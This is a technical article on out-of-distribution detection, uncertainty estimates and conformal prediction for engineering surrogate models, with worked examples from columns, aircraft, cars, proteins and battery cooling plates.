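A kernel density estimate places a bump, K_b, of width b on each training design and adds up the bumps' values at the new design. A low total indicates that the new design is unlike the training data. This takes about as much computation as a nearest-neighbour search, but the result depends on b, and the estimate becomes less accurate as design variables are added.

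The earlier example of joists and girders shows how these measures can disagree. With equal numbers of both, and distances to the nearest training beam in standard deviations, the four new beams score as follows:

| New beam | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest training beam | Inside the support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m span, 150 mm deep | 1.0 | about 0 | yes |
| 6 m span, 300 mm deep | 0 | 0.9 | no |
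| 9 m span, 120 mm deep | 8.1 | 1.6 | no |
| 12 m span, 600 mm deep | 2.0 | 0.9 | no |

The 6 m beam is exactly at the average of the two families, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, although no training beam has a span within 2 m of it. The 12 m beam has a smaller Mahalanobis distance than some of the training girders, which reach 2.6, because it lies on the line through both families. The distance to the nearest training beam separates all three unfamiliar beams from the familiar one. A density estimate with bumps narrower than 0.9 standard deviations would also separate them.

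Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, compared measures of this kind on five public datasets with several types of model. They used each measure to rank the test cases from most to least familiar, then counted how many they could accept before the average error passed a set limit. On average, they could accept 48% of cases with leverage, 46% with the mean distance to five neighbours, and only 25% with the distance to the single nearest neighbour. The spread of an ensemble's predictions did better, at 62%. No measure was reliable across datasets. Leverage, for example, reached 68% on Californian house prices but 27% on the energy use of buildings. The test cases came from an ordinary split of each dataset, so the comparison shows how well a measure ranks familiar cases, not how well it detects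 a shift.

### Setting the cutoff from known errors

The simplest way to set a cutoff is to score some held-out designs and choose the value that 95% of them pass. This fixes the rate of false alarms on familiar designs at 5%, but it doesn't use the model's errors at all. Schultz and colleagues choose the cutoff from errors:

1. Standardise the variables and estimate the density of the training data, using a bump that falls to zero at a fixed distance.
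2. Convert the density at a point x into a dissimilarity, d = 1 − (density at x) / (highest density at any training point). It is 0 where the data are densest and 1 where no bump reaches.
3. Withhold part of the data, train on the rest, and record d and the model's error for each withheld case. Repeat this with random fifths of the data and with whole clusters, so that some withheld cases are really unfamiliar.
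4. Label a withheld case "outside" if its error is at least as large as the typical error from always predicting the average.
5. Choose the cutoff on d that best separates the inside cases from the outside ones, and apply it to new designs.

"Best" here means the highest F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted cases that are inside) and recall (the share of inside cases that the detector accepts). Schultz and colleagues tried four types of model on four materials datasets and a synthetic one. For a random forest that predicted how easily impurity atoms move through metals, 57% of the cases were inside. The detector accepted 89% of those inside cases, and 96% of all the cases it accepted were inside.

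Of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, 18 had an F1 score above 0.7. These scores are limited evidence, because in seven of the 20 the best cutoff accepted practically every case. If 62% of cases are inside, accepting every case gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.62 / 1.62 = 0.77. In all 20 combinations, d ranked the cases better than chance. When Schultz and colleagues averaged the errors over groups of cases with similar d, the separation was perfect in 16 of 20. They warn that this may partly reflect overfitting, since they chose the cutoff on the same groups.

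In their tests on steel data, the detector could recognise different materials but not the steels whose strength a random forest predicted badly. Given 312 steels as training data, it rejected 15 copper, aluminium and unusual iron alloys while accepting 98% of the steels. When the task was to find the badly predicted steels, the best cutoff accepted everything. The group has since included the method in MAST-ML, its open-source software for materials research.

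### Telling proposed designs from training designs

Density is hard to estimate when a design has many variables. Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the training set*, avoid estimating it by training a classifier, which needs no solver results for the new designs:

1. Train the surrogate and let an optimiser search it for new designs.
2. Train a classifier on the inputs alone to tell the training designs from the proposed ones.
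3. For each proposed design, take the classifier's probability ρ that it is a proposal, and compute s = ρ / (1 − ρ).
4. Discard designs with s above a cutoff, such as 10, and choose the best predictions from the rest.

The score s estimates how much more common a design is among the proposals than in the training data. If p_train and p_design are the two densities at x, the classifier's expected loss there is

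−p_train · log(1 − ρ) − p_design · log ρ

Setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero gives p_design / p_train = ρ / (1 − ρ). A design with ρ = 0.9 is therefore nine times as common among the proposals as in the training data.

Damani and colleagues tested the method on the protein shell of a virus that carries gene therapies into cells. They ran an optimiser for 15 rounds from nine starting sequences, then made and measured about 5,000 sequences from all stages of the search. Few design studies have such data, because teams normally test only the designs they expect to work. The surrogate had a low held-out error, but its error grew sharply as the search went on. It predicted that all the sequences from the later rounds would form working viruses, but most did not. The score s rose in step with the error, but ensemble spread did not. The team also filtered the sequences by s or by ensemble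 spread, then picked the 100 with the best predictions. Filtering by s consistently brought them closer to the best measured sequence, and at some cutoffs the 100 included it.

Damani and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the score. A search that keeps returning to one well-sampled region raises s there, although the predictions are no worse, because a surrogate's error at a point depends on how much training data is nearby. They argue that the effect is small in practice. A bigger difficulty may arise when the proposals and the training designs don't overlap at all. A flexible classifier can then separate them perfectly, so every proposal gets a very high score and the ranking is of little use. The team also has to retrain the classifier after each search, and the evidence comes from proteins rather than hardware. Song and colleagues' chip-design method of 2026 applies a related idea during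 the search, by penalising layouts that a network scores as improbable.

### Testing how jumpy the surrogate is

A distance score doesn't depend on the surrogate, so it is the same for a good model and a bad one. *SmOOD* (Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how much the surrogate's output changes when the design changes slightly. A simulated aircraft's performance usually changes smoothly with its dimensions, so a prediction that changes sharply is suspect.

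They worked with the aircraft maker Bombardier on three quantities: the maximum take-off weight, the time to climb to cruising height, and the balanced field length (the runway an aircraft needs to take off safely, or to stop if an engine fails). Each design had 15 variables, and the solver supplied 2,259 designs for training and 1,960 for testing. The method has four steps:

1. Train a ReLU network and measure its errors on validation designs. Label a design OOD if its error exceeds the upper end of a confidence interval for the model's error.
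2. Change each design's inputs slightly, at random, many times. Record the average and variance of the change in output, and the same two statistics for the network's gradient.
3. Train a classifier to recognise the OOD designs from these measurements. Such designs are rare, so generate synthetic examples of them to balance the data.
4. For a new design, keep the surrogate's prediction if the classifier's risk score is below 0.5. Otherwise, run the solver.

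| Quantity | Share of test designs that were OOD | OOD designs caught | Flags that were correct | Error reduction from running the solver on flagged designs | Speed compared with solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 1.2% | 91% | 72% | 47% | 68 times |
| Time to climb | 5.3% | 93% | 70% | 45% | 14 times |
| Field length | 1.1% | 73% | 76% | 12% | 94 times |

On average, SmOOD caught about 85% of OOD designs, and combining the surrogate with the solver gave 35% lower error than the surrogate alone and ran 58 times as fast as the solver. (The speeds come from the reported runtimes. The paper also prints a speedup of 14 for field length, but its average of 58 fits only the higher figure.) The field-length result depends on about 22 OOD designs, so a few more or fewer catches would change it noticeably. A rule based on neighbouring designs caught at most 10%. But Ben Braiek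 and colleagues applied that rule to a Gaussian process, which made its errors on different designs, so the gap doesn't come from the detector alone.

This study uses "OOD" in an unusual sense, for designs that the network predicts badly but that came from the same sampling plan as the training data. The results therefore show that SmOOD can find regions inside the data where the network is inaccurate, but not that it works for extrapolation. There is reason to doubt that it would, because a ReLU network tends to continue in a straight line beyond its data. The column surrogate's gradient would then be the same at λ = 150 as at λ = 85, and a classifier that associates erratic responses to small changes with error would have no basis for flagging the slender column.

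The gains for "hybrid optimisation" were also measured on the 1,960 test designs rather than on designs that an optimiser chose. As the next step, Ben Braiek and colleagues proposed a version that stores the flagged designs and retrains the network on them.

### Missed failures and needless solver runs

Choosing a cutoff means balancing missed failures against needless solver runs. In the time-to-climb test, about 103 of the 1,960 designs were OOD. The detector flagged roughly 137 designs, 96 of them OOD and 41 not, and missed seven OOD designs. A lower cutoff would have caught some of those seven but also flagged more designs that were not OOD.

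The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. The aircraft solver took about 5 seconds per design, so 41 needless runs used less than four minutes. With the 2.9-hour simulations of Yeh's power module, they would have used five days. If a solver run costs c_run, a missed failure costs c_miss, and the probability that the prediction is bad is p, then running the solver is worthwhile when

p > c_run / c_miss

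If a simulation costs €100 and a failed prototype costs €10,000, running the solver is worthwhile whenever the probability of a bad prediction exceeds 1%. SmOOD's risk score can't be used as that probability, because its classifier learned from data with an artificially high share of out-of-distribution designs. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model predicts half of such designs badly.

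High confidence in the accepted designs can require rejecting most of the good ones. In one test by Schultz and colleagues that used chemical similarity as the criterion, the cutoff with the best F1 score accepted 80% of the suitable materials, but only 64% of the materials it accepted were suitable. A stricter cutoff raised that share to 95% but accepted only 20% of the suitable materials.

The cutoff also depends on how accurate the predictions need to be, so a domain of validity is meaningful only together with a stated permitted error. On the synthetic dataset, Schultz and colleagues reduced the permitted error to a quarter of its original value. The best cutoff on d fell from 1.00 to 0.74, and the detector still worked well. When they reduced the permitted error to a hundredth of its original value, only 19% of accepted cases met the limit.

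Missed failures do more harm when an optimiser is searching for designs. Suppose it evaluates 20,000 designs and SmOOD's time-to-climb rates hold for them. About 1,050 would be out of distribution, and about 74 of those would pass the detector. The optimiser favours whichever of the 74 have errors that most overstate their performance, so the final design is more likely to be a missed failure than one would expect from a 7% miss rate. Checking the detector's cutoff on designs from an earlier search would give a more realistic miss rate than checking it on random designs.

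### When distance and error disagree

Distance-based detectors rely on the assumption that predictions get worse further from the data. Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023), in *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*, tested this assumption using the solubility of 20,229 molecules. They trained a tree-based model 1,000 times, each time on a random part of the data, and labelled the 20% of molecules with the largest or most erratic errors as poorly predicted. They then ran 18 standard anomaly detectors on the molecules' structural features and counted a molecule as unusual if at least two flagged it.

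| | Poorly predicted | Well predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual structure | 2,693 | 5,765 |
| Ordinary structure | 1,353 | 10,418 |

The model made poor predictions for 32% of the molecules flagged as unusual and 11% of the rest. About two thirds of the flags were therefore false alarms, and a third of the poor predictions had no flag. Many of the 1,353 molecules had close structural neighbours with very different solubilities, so the model had little chance of predicting them correctly. Measurement errors may explain others. Stricter anomaly detection would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the failures.

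Time to climb is a similar case in aircraft design. Ben Braiek and colleagues note that two nearly identical sets of inputs can produce very different results at take-off, from a fast climb to a failure to leave the ground. A design can therefore be extremely close to a training design and still be on the wrong side of the boundary between these outcomes.

In the column example, distance from the training data does not indicate whether a column has crossed into elastic buckling. The fitted quadratic is exactly right at λ = 120, which is 40 beyond the data. If the training columns had gone up to λ = 126, the quadratic would be the same and a column with λ = 150 would be only 24 beyond the data, but the prediction for it would still be 18% too low. An engineer who knows where regimes change can add that boundary to the domain of validity by hand.

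No detector that examines only the inputs can find relation shift. If a team changes its turbulence model, the same notchback still gets the same score. SmOOD also misses the change, because neither the design nor the surrogate is different. The team can detect the shift only with new outputs, for instance by running the current solver on a few training designs and comparing the results with the stored ones. If it records conditions such as air speed as inputs, however, even a range check will flag a speed outside those in the training data.

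### What counts as close

Every distance measure depends on how the team describes the design. With spans in metres and depths in millimetres, a beam that differs from its neighbour by 2 m in span and 100 mm in depth is √(2² + 100²) = 100.02 away, so the span hardly counts. Standardising the variables fixes the units but treats every variable as equally important, so a change of one standard deviation in paint thickness counts as much as a change of one standard deviation in wall thickness.

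Distances between designs also become more alike as the number of variables grows. The distance between two random designs with p independent, normally distributed variables is about √(2p), give or take 1. With 100 variables that is 14 ± 1, and with 10,000 it is 141 ± 1, so the nearest training design is hardly closer than the furthest. The effect is weaker for real geometries, because their coordinates vary together. For the DrivAerML cars, distances computed from the 16 shape parameters are far more informative than distances computed from surface coordinates. Schultz and colleagues found that their detector worked better with 25 or 50 input features than with larger sets of up to 1,000, although the larger sets lowered its F1 score by only about 0.09.

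When designs have no common parameters, the team has to compare the shapes themselves. This requires enough surface points, and Nerrise and colleagues' distance measure used too few. The shapes' orientation also affects the result. For the sideways Windsor bodies, a raw distance would exaggerate how unusual the shapes were, although it would correctly show that the model's inputs were unusual. Designs can also be closer together when compared by physical variables, as a 50 cm sphere in slow air was when compared by Reynolds number.

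Another option is to measure distance between the values in one of the surrogate's internal layers, which Schultz and colleagues suggest for images and graphs but have not tested. Training shapes these values to suit the prediction task, so they can leave out irrelevant detail, such as the numbering of mesh points, but also detail that matters. If every training bracket is 5 mm thick, a 2 mm bracket may produce almost the same internal values as a 5 mm one. A detector that used only those values would accept the thin bracket, but a range check on the original thickness would flag it.

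## Can a model's own uncertainty estimate be trusted outside its data?

Many surrogates can return a prediction interval, such as 226 to 234 MPa, instead of a single value. The coverage of such intervals is the share of cases in which they contain the true value, so well-calibrated 95% intervals have a coverage of 95%. In most tests, the intervals widen too little on unfamiliar designs, so engineers still need the distance-based detectors described above.

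### Noisy data and missing data

Suppose a laboratory crushes ten nominally identical columns, and they fail at anything from 225 to 235 MPa because steel and workmanship vary. Testing another hundred would pin down the average but would not make the next column any more predictable. This is uncertainty from noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty from missing data, or epistemic uncertainty, shrinks when the team adds relevant data. It is large for a column with λ = 150 if no tested column had a λ above 80. The two add up as variances:

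total variance = variance from missing data + variance from noise

A solver run twice with the same input and settings returns the same output, so simulated data contain almost no noise. But a surrogate never fits its data perfectly, and if it has a noise term, that term absorbs the remaining errors. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, measured how much the noise term and missing data each contributed to the predicted uncertainty of a car surrogate with a Gaussian process as its last layer. The standard deviation from missing data was only about a tenth of the total, so nearly all of the interval's width came from the noise term, which the model had learned from its errors on the training cars.

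### What Gaussian processes and ensembles measure

For noise-free data, a Gaussian process computes its uncertainty from missing data as

variance at x = s² − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

where s² is the variance the model assumes before it has any data, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training design, and K holds the kernel values between the training designs themselves. The training outputs don't appear in this formula. They affect the variance only through the choice of kernel and its settings. Far from the data, k(x) fades to zero, so the variance rises to s² and stops there.

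In the column example, the training outputs have a standard deviation of 13.9 MPa. If fitting sets s to that value, then far from the data the model predicts the training average of 228 MPa, with a 95% interval of 228 ± 1.96 × 13.9, or 201 to 255 MPa. This is the widest the interval can get, but the true failure stress at λ = 150 is 88 MPa, ten standard deviations below the prediction. A longer length scale would keep the prediction on the trend farther from the data, but it would also keep the interval narrow farther out.

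Lawal and colleagues measured how much the choice of kernel affects a model's uncertainty estimates. In one test, a model trained to estimate the wear of a ship's gas turbine at speeds of up to 21 knots had to estimate it at 24 to 27 knots. With a very smooth kernel, the 95% intervals contained every true value, but they were twice as wide as the whole range of the data. With rougher kernels, which had done better on held-out data at low speed, coverage fell to 80%. For the heating loads of buildings, switching from the very smooth kernel to rougher ones raised coverage from 8% to 48%. In both cases, one kernel did better on familiar data, but that result did not indicate how it would behave outside that data.

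An ensemble measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread is the uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, runs one network many times with different units randomly switched off.

The members of an ensemble share part of their error, and the spread of their predictions reflects only the part they don't share. Suppose five ReLU networks fit the training columns and continue past λ = 80 in straight lines, with slopes evenly spaced from −1.22 to −1.32 MPa per unit of λ. At λ = 150 they predict between 107 and 114 MPa. Their average is 110 MPa, and an interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side runs from 105 to 116 MPa. All five overestimate the strength by at least 19 MPa because they continue the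 trend of the stocky columns. Tangsali and colleagues calculate that, under ideal conditions, a spread estimated from five members has a typical relative error of about 35%. Adding members would make that estimate more stable but would not reveal the error they all share.

### Tests under shift

Early tests of calibration under shift mostly used classifiers. Lawal and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Ovadia and others artificially corrupted the inputs, and which helped to establish ensembles as a strong baseline. Their own 2026 benchmark uses shifts that an engineer might meet. In the mild shift, more of the new cases fall towards one end of a variable's range, but they still overlap with the training data. In the severe shift, five of the seven datasets require extrapolation, for example to concrete older than any tested specimen. The other two involve a new type of fault in jet engines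 and an air-quality sensor's first winter. The target coverage for all intervals is 95%.

| Method | Familiar cases | Mild shift | Worst group under mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Boosted trees with a noise estimate only | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% |

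These are averages over the seven datasets. Coverage was lower on the five that require extrapolation, where the 11 methods that always return a finite interval averaged 46%. Every tree-based method had zero coverage for the resistance of yacht hulls at untested speeds.

Tangsali and colleagues trained larger surrogates on 3,252 fastbacks and used them to predict the pressure and friction on 100 cars of each body type. On new fastbacks, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value at 90% of surface points with the Gaussian process, 68% with the ensemble and 51% with dropout. Multiplying the uncertainties by fixed factors, fitted on 100 other fastbacks, brought all three to about 95%. The same correction worked fairly well on estates, which were not in the training data, with coverage of 91 to 95%.

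It did much worse on airfoils. The team trained on angles from about −2.5° to 12.5°, fitted the correction on familiar angles, and tested up to 2.5° beyond that range at both ends. The typical error should match a well-scaled standard deviation, but it was 4.7 times the stated value for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for dropout. Dropout looks better partly because its errors were already large within the training range.

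In both tests, uncertainty grew less than error. On the estates, the pressure error was 18 to 35% higher than on fastbacks, while the stated uncertainty was only 3 to 11% higher. A fixed correction factor can't repair this because it multiplies the uncertainty for both body types equally. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) reports the same pattern for a five-member ensemble in fusion research. The ensemble's intervals widened under shift but still missed the true value too often in the most extreme cases.

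The estimates remain useful for ranking designs by likely error. Even under the severe shift, Lawal and colleagues found a median rank correlation of 0.65 between the ensemble's interval width and its error, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A team with time for ten solver runs could reasonably use them on the ten most uncertain designs, but it should not treat the interval width as a safety margin.

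### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds intervals from errors that a team has actually measured, and it comes with a proof of coverage. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works with any surrogate:

1. Set aside m solved designs that the surrogate did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. Compute the surrogate's absolute error on each one and sort the errors by size.
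3. Choose a permitted miss rate α and compute r = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Let q be the r-th smallest error.
4. For a new design, return the prediction ± q.

The proof requires the m calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the m + 1 cases is equally probable. This holds if they all come independently from the same distribution. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1 among all the errors. The interval contains the true value exactly when that rank is r or lower, so, leaving ties aside,

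probability that the interval contains the true value = r / (m + 1) ≥ 1 − α

This method needs no assumption about the surrogate's accuracy or the shape of its errors. A bad surrogate gets wide intervals. However, the solved designs used for calibration can't be used for training. If r is larger than m, no measured error is large enough and the interval has to be infinite. A finite 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 calibration cases, and a finite 99% interval needs at least 99, which is a lot for a team with a few hundred simulations.

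Suppose the column surrogate is the ReLU network that continues the slope at the edge of the data, and the team calibrates it on 19 columns with λ between 20 and 80. For 90% coverage, r = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-largest error. If that error is 2 MPa, the intervals are:

| λ | 90% interval | True failure stress |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 228 to 232 MPa | 230 MPa |
| 80 | 197 to 201 MPa | 199 MPa |
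| 150 | 109 to 113 MPa | 88 MPa |

At λ = 150, the interval is as narrow as at λ = 50, but the true value lies more than ten half-widths below the prediction. An engineer who designs to the lower end of the interval, 109 MPa, would still wrongly conclude that the design meets the earlier requirement of 105 MPa. The interval is even more misleading for the quadratic that fits the training curve exactly. Its calibration errors are all zero, so its interval at λ = 150 is the single value 72 MPa.

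Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee does not apply here, because a column with λ = 150 is not exchangeable with columns whose λ is between 20 and 80. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, split conformal prediction covered 96% of familiar cases but 48% under the severe shift. Scaling the errors by a Gaussian process's standard deviation, so that the intervals widen away from the data, raised coverage under the severe shift to 75%, but the intervals were then on average two thirds as wide as the whole range of the data.

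### Weighting for covariate shift

If the new designs come from a different but known distribution, the team can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble them. Tibshirani and others proposed this in 2019. Each design gets a weight equal to a density ratio,

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x)

which a classifier can estimate, as in the method of Damani and colleagues. Each calibration error then has a share of the total weight:

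share of error j = w(x_j) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_m) + w(x_new))

The threshold q is now the error at which the running total of the shares, starting from the smallest error, first reaches 1 − α. This rule is the same as the earlier one when all the weights are equal. If the weights are known, the coverage guarantee holds under covariate shift.

The total weight includes the new design's own weight, but the new design's error is unknown. If 19 calibration columns each have a weight of 1 and a new column has a weight of 2, the calibration columns hold 19/21 = 90.5% of the total, so a 90% interval can still use the largest calibration error. If the new column has a weight of 3, the calibration columns hold only 19/22 = 86.4%, which is less than the required 90%, so the interval becomes infinite.

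At λ = 150, the training density is zero, so the density ratio is infinite and the calibration columns get no weight. The method therefore returns an interval from minus to plus infinity. This interval is certain to contain the true failure stress, but the engineer learns from it only that there are no relevant data. Reweighting can't give a more useful interval, because none of the calibration columns buckled elastically.

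Lawal and colleagues found that weighting works under mild shift. Across six datasets, it raised average coverage from 91% to 95%, and coverage of the worst group from 83% to 92%. But 26% of the intervals were infinite, mostly where a few calibration cases had nearly all the weight. Using the exact density ratio instead of an estimate did not reduce that share. On the five extrapolation datasets, 98% of the intervals were infinite, which is the right response. The finite intervals were less trustworthy, because an estimated ratio can be finite where the true one is not. The few finite intervals for old concrete had only 67% coverage. Weighting also can't correct a relation shift, because the weights depend only on the inputs.

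### Intervals for designs the model has chosen

Even when every candidate resembles the training data, the guarantee can fail for the design that a search selects. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good designs with prediction errors of standard deviation 5, a 90% interval is the prediction ± 8.2, and about 900 of the intervals contain the true value. But the model overestimates the design with the highest prediction by 16 on average, and the chance that this design's interval contains the true value is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

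Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, extended the weighted method to this feedback covariate shift, in which the distribution of new designs depends on the training data. Their method tests candidate values y for the new design's unknown result, one at a time:

1. Add the new design to the training data as if its result were y.
2. Remove one training design, refit the model on the rest, and record its error on the removed design.
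3. Work out how probable it is that a search using the refitted model would have proposed the removed design. Divide this by the removed design's density under the training distribution to get its weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every training design. For the new design, use the model fitted to the original data.
5. Keep y in the interval if the new design's error is no larger than the weighted threshold q.

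Ordinary weighting uses one fixed distribution of new designs. This method instead works out, for each training design, what the search would have proposed if that design had been the unknown one. This restores the symmetry that the coverage proof relies on.

The first of the protein experiments used laboratory measurements of brightness for all 8,192 combinations of 13 two-way choices in a fluorescent protein, so the team could look up the true result of any proposed design. They trained a linear model with interaction terms on 96, 192 or 384 of the proteins and sampled new ones with probability proportional to e^(b × prediction), so a higher b favours high predictions more strongly. Over 2,000 trials per setting, coverage for blue brightness stayed close to the 90% target and reached at most 92.4%. But many intervals spanned the entire range of measured brightness with 96 training proteins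 at b = 4, and with 96 or 192 at b = 6. The ordinary weighted method has no guarantee here, though in these tests it erred towards intervals that were wider than necessary.

The intervals also helped determine how hard to search. Predicted red brightness kept rising with b, which by itself would have favored a harder search. Above b = 2, however, the whole interval was less often above the brightness of one of the two parent proteins.

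The direct method takes a lot of computation because it refits the model many times. With 96 training proteins and 111 candidate values, it fits 97 × 111 = 10,767 models for a single design. Linear models and Gaussian processes need only 97 fits, because their predictions change linearly with the candidate value y. Large neural networks have no such shortcut, so Fannjiang and colleagues split the data instead in a second experiment, on the shell of a gene-therapy virus. Once a model is fixed, calibration cases that were not used to train it are independent of the designs it proposes, and ordinary weighting is valid again. Coverage was very close to 90%, but at the strongest search setting, more than 17% of the proposed designs had infinite intervals. The experiment used 10,000 calibration sequences from a set of 8.5 million.

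Both versions need the probability that the search proposes a given design. A sampler provides this directly, and for other randomised searches the team can estimate it by running the search many times. A deterministic optimiser that returns one best point from a continuous range has no such density, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also requires that the training distribution be able to produce every design the search might propose. The fluorescence experiment met this condition because the team drew the training proteins uniformly from all 8,192 combinations. An optimiser that increases a thickness beyond its simulated limit violates it.

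### Average coverage and the design that matters

All these guarantees are averages over many draws of the data and many new designs, so coverage can be high where a decision is easy and low where it is critical. Under the 210 MPa requirement, for example, the critical columns are those with λ near 71. If λ is spread evenly from 20 to 80, a quarter of the columns have λ above 65. Intervals that cover 69% of this quarter and 97% of the other columns still cover 90% overall. Lawal and colleagues note that no method with finite data can guarantee coverage for every individual input. They instead report the coverage of the worst group, which in several of their datasets is the group furthest from the training data.

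In *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between average and individual coverage on cars. They used 400 DrivAerML cars for training and calibration and 50 for testing, with a target coverage of 90%. For the drag coefficient, the surrogate's own intervals contained the true value for 84% of the test cars. Conformal calibration raised this to 94%, or 47 cars, two more than the target requires. They pooled the calibration errors of five models and applied them to a sixth, trained on all 400 cars, so the exact proof above does not cover their intervals.

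For surface pressure, they compared three ways of setting the width:

| Width of the intervals | Surface points covered | Cars with less than 90% of points covered | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 92.9% | 2 of 50 | 100% |
| Varies by point, with errors pooled over all points | 90.3% | 15 of 50 | 77% |
| Varies by point, with one error score per car | 92.8% | 6 of 50 | 87% |

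On average, the second method has the narrowest intervals and meets its coverage target, but its coverage falls short on 15 of the 50 cars and is 84% or less on the worst few. Errors at neighbouring points tend to occur together, so thousands of points on one car amount to far fewer independent tests. The third method instead gives each car one score, the scaled error that 90% of its points stay below, and sets the threshold from those scores.

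The same mistake can occur with repeated measurements of a machine. On the jet-engine data, Lawal and colleagues calibrated split conformal prediction first on whole engines and then on individual records, some from engines that the model had trained on. Coverage on new engines without the new fault was 96% with whole-engine calibration and 90% with record-level calibration. In the worst band of remaining life, these figures were 90% and 78%.

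Jia and colleagues used only cars from DrivAerML, so their results apply to new variants of one notchback. They warn that the coverage of the model's uncertainty intervals may not hold for a geometry far from those cars, and they recommend running CFD whenever a drag target falls inside the interval.

A design usually has to meet several limits at once, which makes average coverage even less informative. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) predicts 14 quantities for each wing. If each had an independent 95% interval, all 14 intervals would be right for only 0.95¹⁴ = 49% of wings. When the team calibrated each quantity separately, all 14 were right for 58% of familiar wings and 28% of wings from the edges of the design space. Calibrating on the largest of the 14 errors raised these shares to 95% and 74%. A further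 adjustment for how well the data supported each design raised the share at the edges to 91% but widened the intervals.

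## What can engineers do when a design falls outside the data?

When a detector flags a design, a team can reject it, run the high-fidelity solver on it, simulate similar designs and retrain the surrogate, or adapt the surrogate using only the new designs' inputs. The team can also prepare by choosing a surrogate that extrapolates well. The table orders these options by how much they rely on the surrogate outside its original data.

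| Option | Main cost | Covariate shift | Relation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the design | Loses good designs | Avoids it | Avoids it only if the team knows about the change |
| Run the solver | One run per flagged design | Repairs it for that design | Repairs it if the solver and settings are current |
| Add local data and retrain | Tens to hundreds of runs | Repairs it near the new data | Repairs it if the team drops or marks the old outputs |
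| Adapt without new outputs | A little computation | Sometimes reduces the error | Cannot repair it |
| Train for extrapolation | Some accuracy on familiar designs | Can reduce the error near the edge of the data | Cannot repair it |

### Rejecting the design

Rejecting designs outside the data requires no simulation, but it can discard the best designs along with the bad ones. *Estimating parameter space limits for industrial processes with in-distribution data* (2025) notes that limited data restrict industrial models to a small fraction of the possible settings. The excluded share grows quickly with the number of variables. If the data cover 80% of the range engineers want for each of ten independent variables, they cover about 11% of the combinations (0.8¹⁰).

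Jeong, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Risk-Aware Generative Inpainting for Optimized Design Editing of EV Battery Cooling Channels*, limit the use of their surrogate model to designs within its training range. Their system improves the cooling plate of an electric-car battery by redrawing parts of its channel, and the surrogate scores each new layout on temperature, evenness of temperature, pressure drop and number of corners. When they simulated 120 pairs of edited layouts, the surrogate agreed with CFD on which layout was better in 116 pairs. All these layouts were within the range of pressure drops in the training data. Outside that range, the surrogate's error was 3.2 to 3.4 times as large, so Jeong and colleagues treat the range as a "deployment gate" and recommend returning to the solver for layouts beyond it.

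Pressure drop is an output, so before running the solver a team can only check its predicted value. Checking that this value falls within the range of the training outputs won't catch the error if the surrogate wrongly predicts an in-range value for a design outside the data. In the column example, the tree predicts 199 MPa at λ = 150, which is within its training outputs of 199 to 247 MPa, but the true value is 88 MPa. The team therefore needs to check the inputs as well.

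The input check should cover the format of the data. An earlier version of the battery system passed channels to the surrogate without their inlet and outlet connections. The software raised no error and the scores looked plausible, but their correlation with the physics was only about 0.04, and they reversed the ranking of two editing methods.

### Running the solver

A fallback policy states in advance which designs go to the solver as well as the surrogate, and what happens if their results differ. For each design it covers, the policy corrects errors from covariate shift, and also those from relation shift if the team runs the solver with the current settings. The solver will still miss any failure mode that the simulation leaves out. For example, a finite element run that computes only the compressive stress in a column would pass the slender column at λ = 150, because finding the buckling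 load requires a separate analysis.

If the surrogate takes almost no time and the policy sends a fraction f of designs to the solver, the process runs about 1/f times as fast as the solver alone. SmOOD's hybrid optimisation flagged 7% of designs in the time-to-climb test, which gives the reported factor of 14. A search that moves away from the data would trigger more flags, and at 50% the process would be only twice as fast. Sending every design to the solver often takes too long. One battery layout takes about ten minutes on 64 cores, and Jeong and colleagues scored about a million layouts, which would have taken the solver 19 years on those cores.

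Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design*, built a fallback policy into a search for low-drag cars. They simulated 150 variants each of one people carrier, one SUV and one sedan. Their surrogate first compresses a car's surface points into a list of numbers, h. Several small networks, called experts, each predict the drag coefficient from h, and another network sets their weights:

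predicted drag = w₁E₁(h) + … + w_nE_n(h)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so different experts can specialise in different kinds of car. On 45 held-out cars from the three families, the average error was 1.16%.

After each search, the policy handles the best design as follows:

1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of its h from the average of the training cars, and find the percentage of training cars that are no further out.
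2. If this is 60% or less, accept the design.
3. Otherwise, run CFD. Accept the design if the prediction was within 2.5% of the CFD result and CFD confirms an improvement on the original car.
4. If either test fails, simulate more designs nearby, retrain the surrogate and search again.

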